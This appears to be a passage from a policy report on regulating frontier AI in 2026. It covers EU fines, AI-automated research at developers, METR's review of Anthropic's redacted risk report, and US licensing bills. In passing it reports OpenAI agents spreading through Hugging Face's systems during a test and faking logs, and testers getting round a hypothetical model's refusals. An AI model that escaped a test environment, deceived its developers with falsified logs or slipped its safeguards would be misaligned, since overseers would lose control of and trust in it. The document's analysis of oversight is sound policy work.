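The coding tool in Paris would be one of these systems if it counts as in service, so officials might be able to inspect the office where the engineers use it. They would still need to suspect a breach of a rule that applies to the tool. Most of those rules concern high-risk uses, and writing training code is not one of them. The powers also end at the EU's borders, and the weights, the training records and most of the staff are probably in California.

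### Eleven days of turnover

A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies if a developer ignores a formal request for information or refuses to let the office test its model. California's Attorney General, who complains of receiving blog posts in response to subpoenas, cannot threaten a comparable penalty under SB 53.

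Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of a company's revenue. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter for a year, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Because the European maximum is based on worldwide turnover, a company cannot lower it by selling little in Europe.

The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which makes a large difference in an industry growing this fast. If a company's revenue had risen tenfold since then, the maximum fine would equal roughly one day of its current revenue. Fines can also be lower than the 3% maximum, because officials must set them in proportion to the breach and the Court of Justice can reduce them.

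### Objections about cost and vagueness

The EU has conceded part of industry's complaint about cost. The preamble to the July amendment describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Both problems concern high-risk systems. The rules for the largest models never depended on those standards and bind a small number of companies that can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. For these companies, the cost of extra staff and paperwork is modest.

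Delay could be a bigger burden for companies. Twenty business days of access for evaluators is four weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after the full version of GPT-5.6. A company that waited for the evaluators to finish before continuing would lose much of that interval. But the twenty days are only a recommendation, and evaluators can start on a nearly finished version while the developer continues its own tests. Companies can also skip outside evaluation of minor updates. The delay is justified for a model with new and dangerous abilities, but perhaps not for every model above a threshold that more and more models cross as the technology improves.

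The complaint about vagueness has more force. The code repeatedly refers to "adequate" access, "appropriate" resources and "acceptable" risk. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the Act works as a continuing experiment in which regulators learn as they go, and that this makes the environment less stable for business. The Commission can answer that a precise rule written in 2024 would have missed tests in which hundreds of agents work together, and that a company unsure what "adequate" means can ask the AI Office. But these conversations are private, so competitors and the public won't learn what officials may have told the company they expect unless the office starts to publish its conclusions.

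Uncertainty about what a duty requires is easier to tolerate than uncertainty about whether the duty exists. A company can discuss the right number of evaluators with an official, but it is unlikely to bring up a model that it believes the Act does not cover. California avoided this problem by naming internal use in the statute. The EU could have done the same in the amendment that legislators signed on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

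## AI used inside the company to build the next AI

Automated AI research, the use of AI models to build their successors, affects every model a company makes afterwards. By the autumn of 2026, it was routine at the largest developers.

### How much of the work models do

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the figure at eight times the 2021 to 2025 level.

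Research output need not grow as fast as the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculated that eight times as much code implied more than a doubling of a researcher's effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the ratings behind that estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

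In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. This suggests that a developer can hand over most of its coding to AI without getting better models any sooner.

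Then, at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts may refer to different months or use different definitions of a speed-up, and Google has the data to resolve the difference.

A legislature could regulate automated AI research with a rule that applies once AI writes a certain share of a company's code, which the company can easily count. On these figures, the rule would have covered both Anthropic and Google, although only Anthropic was reporting faster progress.

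### Twice as fast, or twelve times

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

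The main evidence METR could publish is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

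METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher average estimate in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how this could be compatible with METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

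Models improve because developers use more computation and find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two to four while computation still contributes one would require better methods to contribute three, so developers would have to find them three times as fast. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experimental computation matter equally, getting three times the output from the same chips takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times the labour. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find raises this to roughly ten, though Cotra calls that figure very uncertain.

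A developer could therefore tell a regulator that AI had multiplied its work by 45, by 12 or by two, depending on whether it counted code, employees' impressions or progress in its models. A law that requires developers to report a speed-up needs to specify the measure, but any measure may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded from tests of public models that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

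### Four sets of rules and three gaps

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT compared how well four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, covered AI used inside a company: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

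They read each text closely for provisions that could apply to internal use, and worked out which systems those provisions covered, when a developer had to reassess a system, and what a regulator would learn. They did not study how companies behaved under the rules, and could hardly have done so, because SB 53 had only just come into force and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. They used the narrower definition of internal use, which excludes models that are also on sale, but most of their findings apply to those models too.

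| | Covers internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, but untested | When it judges that capabilities have materially changed | A general framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only on models placed on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, with key words undefined | At fixed intervals, and when its own criteria require | Quarterly summaries and incidents |
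| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in similar words, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | In part | Before release | Code, data and weights, on request |

The first gap is unclear scope, which the last section described in the EU's case. The federal bill would require all covered developers to hand over material on request, but its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. It defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not apply to a company that used its model only internally.

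The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that the rules assess a system at fixed moments, while the system keeps changing. Developers release models in versions because customers want a stable product. They don't have to do this for internal models, which they can retrain every day on the company's own code, connect to other models, or split into variants for different teams. A model can also go from being an experiment to being something the whole company relies on, with no specific date for the change.

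The third gap is that only the company has information about its internal use, which produces none of the outside signals that a release does. Incident reports and whistleblowers help, but Kwon and Casper point out that these mostly reveal failures. A regulator who has never seen normal operations has little to compare a failure with.

### Needing the facts before asking for them

Together, these gaps create a circular problem. A regulator normally has to establish that a law covers a company before it can demand the company's records and decide whether it has complied. But when a company uses a model only internally, the regulator needs those records to establish that the law applies.

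A little-known company could train a model on its own chips with 2 × 10^26 operations, announce nothing and use the model to work on its successor. An official who suspected this would need the training records to show that the company had crossed the threshold, but the company could reply that it has to provide records only if it has done so. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, data and weights, which is more than California can demand under SB 53, but officials would still have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could break such a law for years before an employee reported it or the model was released.

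The problem is less severe for well-known companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which SB 53 clearly applies. Officials know these companies but may not know which models they have. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 but had not released it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). An official who had not heard of this model could not have asked for its test results.

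New York partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The register will list companies but not the models they run. Tax authorities deal with a similar difficulty by requiring returns even from people who may owe nothing. Under a comparable rule for AI, any company with enough chips to train a frontier model would have to list the models it was running, even if it thought no other duty applied.

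### What California receives every quarter

The strongest existing duty is in California's SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. New York's version takes effect in January 2027. None of the other rules in Kwon and Casper's study regularly gives a government information about ordinary internal use before something goes wrong.

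The office receives only summaries, without the test results, methods or logs behind them, and SB 53 provides no way to check them. The summaries also have to cover only catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. A developer whose models had doubled the speed at which it built new ones could probably leave that out if it judged that no catastrophe was likely to result.

A separate provision requires developers to describe in their published frameworks how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally". That phrase has caused the most trouble. The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the length of time, the amount of computation, or how far the company relies on the results.

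Suppose 20 researchers use a new model to direct 5,000 agents that run experiments day and night, while 3,000 other employees use an older model to draft emails. A regulator should care about the new model, but only the older one is in extensive use if use is measured by the number of staff. Measuring use by computation would identify the new model instead.

Kwon and Casper consider the threshold for using a model "extensively" inside the company the most notable undefined boundary in the state laws. It matters a little less than they suggest, because the quarterly summaries cover any amount of internal use. Some companies also clearly meet the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. The ambiguity is more useful to a company that wants to delay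 its review until it has already used a model for months.

One remedy would be to require a review once the total computation spent on running a model passed a limit. Kwon and Casper note that this would be hard to game but might not track risk closely. Another possible trigger is the date when most employees gained access to a model, which METR used to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. That date is easy to record, but a company could avoid the review by giving the model to slightly under half its staff, and a review based on it would not cover the 20 researchers.

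### Thirteen small updates

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March the system may be substantially different, although no single change required a disclosure.

Suppose a developer reports to California on 31 March, when its model scores 40 out of 100 on an internal test of research tasks. The developer's framework requires a new risk assessment if an update raises the score by 5% or more over the previous version. Each week for the next 13 weeks, the developer retrains the model and the score rises by 4%, so no update triggers a new assessment. By 30 June the score is 40 × 1.04^13, or about 67, which is two thirds higher than the score of the model the developer assessed.

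Meanwhile, the company has made other changes that the test does not measure. In April it let the model edit the code that trains new models. In May it let the model start small training runs without asking, and in June it let the model give tasks to other copies of itself. Each change seemed a modest extension of the one before. The company can truthfully repeat the March assessment in its June summary, because its rules never required a new one.

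The developer could fix the first part of this problem by comparing each update with the last version it assessed instead of the previous week's. The second update would then cross the limit, since two rises of 4% make a little over 8%. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A careful reader might therefore spot the weakness, but no official can order the company to correct it. New permissions need a separate rule. The EU's code comes closer to providing one, because it lists access to additional tools as a reason to update a model report, but the company still judges whether the change is material.

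Faster progress makes the interval between reports more important. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in three months as it did in six months before October 2025.

### What METR saw, and what Anthropic removed

No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and the assessment shows that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company volunteers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". It included training metrics, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not able to try them.

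Anthropic could refuse any request. Partway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An inspector with a legal right to the records would at least not depend on the company's permission for future access.

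Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to state where it had relied on removed evidence. Readers can therefore see that METR had stronger support for its conclusions than the report shows, but they cannot judge that support.

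The public version of the August risk report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, Brinsa reports, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

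The difference matters because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

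Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report drew too much from a small survey about how people used the model.

The public sentence in August was defensible, but it concealed how close the company thought it was to its own threshold. These reviews bear directly on SB 53 because California's emergency office receives the same kind of document every quarter, a summary written by the company, and has no private version to compare it with.

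### The case for secrecy

Anthropic defends the redactions by arguing that details of how it speeds up its research could help other developers do the same, a concern that goes beyond ordinary commercial secrecy. If that is right, publishing them would hasten what METR is worried about. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made this argument but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

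Anthropic has also withheld the material from a legislature for the same reason. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report or the missing information, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Kwon and Casper recognise another worry, that secrets given to a government can get out through hacking or public-records laws.

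This is a strong argument against publication but a weaker one against confidential disclosure, because Anthropic has already trusted METR's staff with most of the material. Regulators in other industries already get this kind of access. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results to their regulator before and during testing. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

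A subpoena produces only the documents that exist on one date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed giving the federal government confidential access to information about this kind of work. If Congress required companies to provide that access, a company could not drop an awkward check halfway through, and officials could ask several developers for the same measurements. They might then learn whether the reported differences between Anthropic's and Google's progress are real or come from different ways of measuring it.

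Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential reports. Developers would add the underlying test data and methods, the government would set criteria for an adequate assessment, and certain capabilities would trigger closer scrutiny. Officials could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks, as auditors in Illinois may have to from 2028. The public would still have to trust someone else's judgement of evidence it could not see. But officials could publish each company's rate of progress on a common measure, since knowing a figure such as 1.97 would not help a competitor reach it.

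The government would also need people who could understand the records. METR's assessment of one company took the equivalent of two and a half specialists eleven weeks, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

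## Approval before release: the licensing model in practice and in the US bills

In California, New York and the EU, a developer that has filed the required reports can release a model without waiting for approval. China has run something close to a licensing system since 2023, and in the summer of 2026 the US government began doing something similar without a law.

### How a chatbot gets approval in China

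China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to almost every public chatbot.

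The provider first tests its own model, or pays an assessor to do so, against the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service. A national standards committee issued these in February 2024, and they became a national standard in November 2025. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions.

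The provider then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model before passing the application to the national office, which can test the model again. If the national office is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. A company that only builds on a listed model goes through a simpler local registration.

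The measures call this a filing and don't explicitly require the provider to wait. But Baidu, which showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after officials had cleared the first group of services.

The tests concern what a chatbot says more than what it can do. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other groups include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could meet every percentage above and still be very good at breaking into computers. Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without filing anything under these rules.

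### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

The American system began with voluntary testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

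On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as an order to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would share frontier models for review, and it expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As the legal journal Just Security points out, the president would have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to impose such a requirement lawfully.

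Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the measure also affected Americans, because it forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access.

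Shortly before OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6, the administration asked it to stagger the release, with the government approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. On 26 June OpenAI gave a preview to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told users this was "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

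No law required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat, and that the government now runs a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI, but the company had no published conditions to meet, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions and appeal against a refusal.

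### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The White House finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Conner (2026), who also wrote the American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. The administration had agreed in September to a deal with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents, but later declined to hand over the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

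The testing centre has become less open as its work has become more important. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed, Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). The arrangement raised concerns because the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

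On 29 September several developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

As of early December 2026, no federal AI law requires a developer to submit a model for testing, follow the framework, delay a release on request or keep to the accord. Of the measures described here, only the export control order was binding. The government can use export controls, a very strong power designed for another purpose, or make requests, which work as long as companies fear that power.

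### Four ways to write the law

Congress could replace these requests with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main bills as of 4 December, when none had become law. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

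Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which has changed more than once, began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have had the testing centre license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check developers. These verifiers would have reported to the centre at least twice a year. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

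The draft's list of reportable incidents also differed from California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft did not require anyone to have suffered harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have been more likely to qualify than under California's list, but the agents' faked logs alone would not have counted.

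In July, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte turned the draft into a bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill's three groups of developers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, have a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. About five companies would be in this last group.

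King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the verifier would judge whether a company's framework, if properly followed, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. This would fix the main weakness of California's SB 53 and the Illinois audits, because an outsider could reject a framework that committed the company to very little.

Trahan's revised bill still relies on verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The July bill would have stopped states from regulating development, but none of the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, as recently as September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would both let the government block unsafe models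 and override state AI laws.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would make the Department of Energy responsible for testing. Developers would have to take part in its programme, and the department would send each one a report on the results, but the bill doesn't set a pass mark.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft proposal that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

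| | Who tests? | Who decides? | On what standard? | Does the release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator's conditions for approval | Yes, for approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | The developer, once it has taken part | Cooperation with the programme | Only until the developer complies |
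| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government sues | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only if the court orders it |

### A model that can attack waterworks

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to start selling access on 1 March. Outside testers find that the model can write working attacks on the software that controls water treatment plants. It normally refuses, but the testers get round its refusals within an afternoon. Nobody knows of any group planning such an attack.

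Under the MONITOR Act, a verifier would report these results and the regulator would have to decide how to respond. If the regulator had not approved the model by 1 March, the company would have to wait. The company would bear the cost of each week's delay, so it would have a strong reason to improve the safeguards quickly.

The FRONTIER Act would produce the same evidence, but the company could begin selling on 1 March unless the regulator had already blocked the model. To block it, an official would need to notice the problem in time and defend the decision without a binding federal standard. An experienced regulator might manage this, but a new one facing a company's lawyers for the first time might ask for more information instead and miss the date.

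Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company that cooperated with the Department of Energy could release its model even if the department's report on it was alarming. A company that refused to take part could not release even a harmless model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. The requirement makes more sense as a way to gather evidence than as a safety rule, and the bill would require the department to recommend a permanent system to Congress within a year.

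Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court. The government's lawyers could easily prove that the model was dangerous and its safeguards weak, but the company would answer that no catastrophe was imminent because no attack was in preparation. If the judge agreed, the company would start selling the model on schedule.

Its case would be much better if an intelligence agency had caught a group preparing to use the model, but by then the government would be relying on luck.

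### Models that nobody releases

The company could avoid all of these decisions by keeping the model to itself. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, and the Risk Evaluation Act's ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of that act would at least have required safety frameworks to cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act, another draft, would require tests before internal use as well. Without rules on internal use, the company could use its waterworks model to build a successor during the months of waiting.

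A release decision may have little to do with the most immediate danger, as GPT-5.6 shows. The government cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Three days later, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models spreading through Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests. The approval, right or wrong, did not make OpenAI's testing any safer.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, a regulator cannot undo a mistaken approval. If the company instead runs the waterworks model on its own servers, the regulator can approve it for three months, watch what happens and withdraw the approval. Testers should therefore examine an open model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them. The White House framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios, and officials are discussing limits on the use of Chinese models separately. An American approval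 law would have little power over a developer in China that published its weights there.

### What happens when the regulator is late

A law that requires approval also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under US chemicals law until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act so that production could not start until the agency had reached a finding on the chemical. Since then, reviews have often taken longer than 90 days.

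If a regulator is short of staff, a rule that approves models when a deadline passes will let more of them through by default, while a rule that requires a positive decision will delay them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed AI scheme for the first problem. The evaluator could not block a model, and a missed deadline would let the model through, so the scheme's force would depend on its staffing. One compromise would be to let hosted models go ahead when the deadline passes, because the regulator can still withdraw them, but to require a positive decision before anyone publishes weights.

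METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took two and a half staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, gives a rough basis for estimating how many people a regulator would need. If the six companies in the accord each submitted a major model every two months, the regulator would receive 36 a year. At 27.5 person-weeks each, the reviews would take 990 person-weeks, or about 22 people working 46 weeks a year. If every model needed four reviews of that size, for instance on hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the regulator would need about 86 people.

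Congress could afford 86 specialists at $500,000 each. They would cost $43 million, and the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would be harder to recruit people who understood the models and did not expect to work for the developers next. Using private verifiers would move much of this work out of the government, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor verifier.

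The calculation assumes that reviewers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Washington Examiner piece defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. That lack of tests would also be a reason to doubt that an early approval is worth much.

### Delay and the advantage of size

RANE, a risk intelligence company, warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delay can be expensive for developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, a 12-day delay would cost about $220 million in revenue and a 90-day delay almost $1.7 billion. A 90-day review would also have kept the full GPT-5.6 off the market until after its successor was ready.

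A review as short as GPT-5.6's would be much easier to justify, at least for models with new and dangerous abilities. The waterworks model could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage, California's legal threshold for a catastrophe, and most of the loss would fall on people who don't share in the company's profits. The comparison with China is also weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies already need clearance for public chatbots. However, that clearance is mainly about content, and a company that only publishes weights may not need it.

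Another objection is that large companies would end up controlling the system. They can afford lawyers and months of testing, and they have the experts officials will ask for help with the standards. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, which critics could see as an attempt to keep out competitors. OpenAI was less enthusiastic three years later, when the government delayed the company's own model.

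The July FRONTIER Act answered part of this objection by placing its heaviest duties on about five companies. Supporters quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said this would leave smaller firms free to build new technology. The Act would do less about the influence of the five companies. Each would hire its own verifier, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A verifier that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to be lenient. A licence helps because the regulator can withdraw it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have no licence to withdraw, so the quality of the evaluators is a more serious problem in that design than in the others.

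### Political misuse

The most serious objection is that an official who can hold back a model can ask for something in return. Critics on the left and right both make it. The James Madison Institute warns against holding models "hostage for political concessions", and imagines officials asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress describes a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or approves the products of a company in which his family has invested. Nobody has shown that either happened in 2026. But the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract when it restricted the company's models, and a political motive is hard to rule out when the framework is unpublished.

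China's system shows that the worry is realistic. The same officials use a single procedure to check chatbots for both discrimination and disloyalty to the state.

A statute could narrow this power. Tech Policy Press, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests keeping the most sensitive tests classified while publishing the criteria for which models need review. The Center for American Progress objects mainly to a power that one person can use in secret. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

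Anthropic's draft guards against misuse by sending the decision to a judge, but its standard for blocking a release is so demanding that the waterworks model would probably pass. Congress could keep the judge and set a less demanding standard. The Great American AI Act would also have sent the decision to a court, but the process started with a verifier's finding that the product was too dangerous to release. A law could let the regulator block a release for 30 days on such a finding, with written reasons, and require it to persuade a court to extend the block. Under such a law, OpenAI would have received the government's reasons in June and could have challenged them.

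## Limits on research and on the pace of progress

A developer waiting for permission to release a model can use that model in the meantime to build a better one. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit this work as well. Its sponsors in the House of Representatives, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported.

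### A power to slow research

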